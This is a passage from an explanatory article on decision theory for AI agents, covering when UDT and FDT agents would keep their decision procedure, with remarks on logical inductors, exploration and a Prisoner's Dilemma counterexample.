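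Exploration avoids that restriction, but it brings back the danger that an agent trying everything will eventually try something disastrous. Assuming constant payoffs leaves this danger out, because it implies that no action can make later choices worse. The approach also needs many rounds, so it doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

In every case, the predecessor and the successor share one logical inductor. The note leaves open what happens if the successor has its own, as it usually would when one agent builds another. Demski took up a related question in 2026, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, an AI safety training programme. He planned to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and ask when one should trust the other. These agents update on what they learn, so an answer would not directly extend the theorems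 about UDT.

### Functional decision theory

Nobody appears to have published a comparable theorem for FDT. *AGI Safety Literature Review* says that FDT "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of CDT and EDT, but this judgement is based on particular problems. Yudkowsky and Soares show that FDT agents never take a dominated action, if one judges dominance by supposing different outputs of the agent's function. They add that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so passing this test doesn't show that an FDT agent would keep its decision procedure.

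The short proof for UDT 1.1 could be adapted to the form of FDT that chooses whole policies. The agent would set the node for its policy in the graph instead of conditioning on the policy. The fairness assumption would require the graph to give the same expected payoff to any two policies with the same effective policy. The remaining steps would be unchanged. But FDT has no general method for drawing the graph, so the assumption could be checked only one problem at a time.

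The form of FDT that chooses one action at a time would also need a coordination assumption. Without one, the theorem would be false. Two copies that learn different roles in a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs both defect, but before learning their roles they would have given up some of their payoff to replace the rule that makes them defect.
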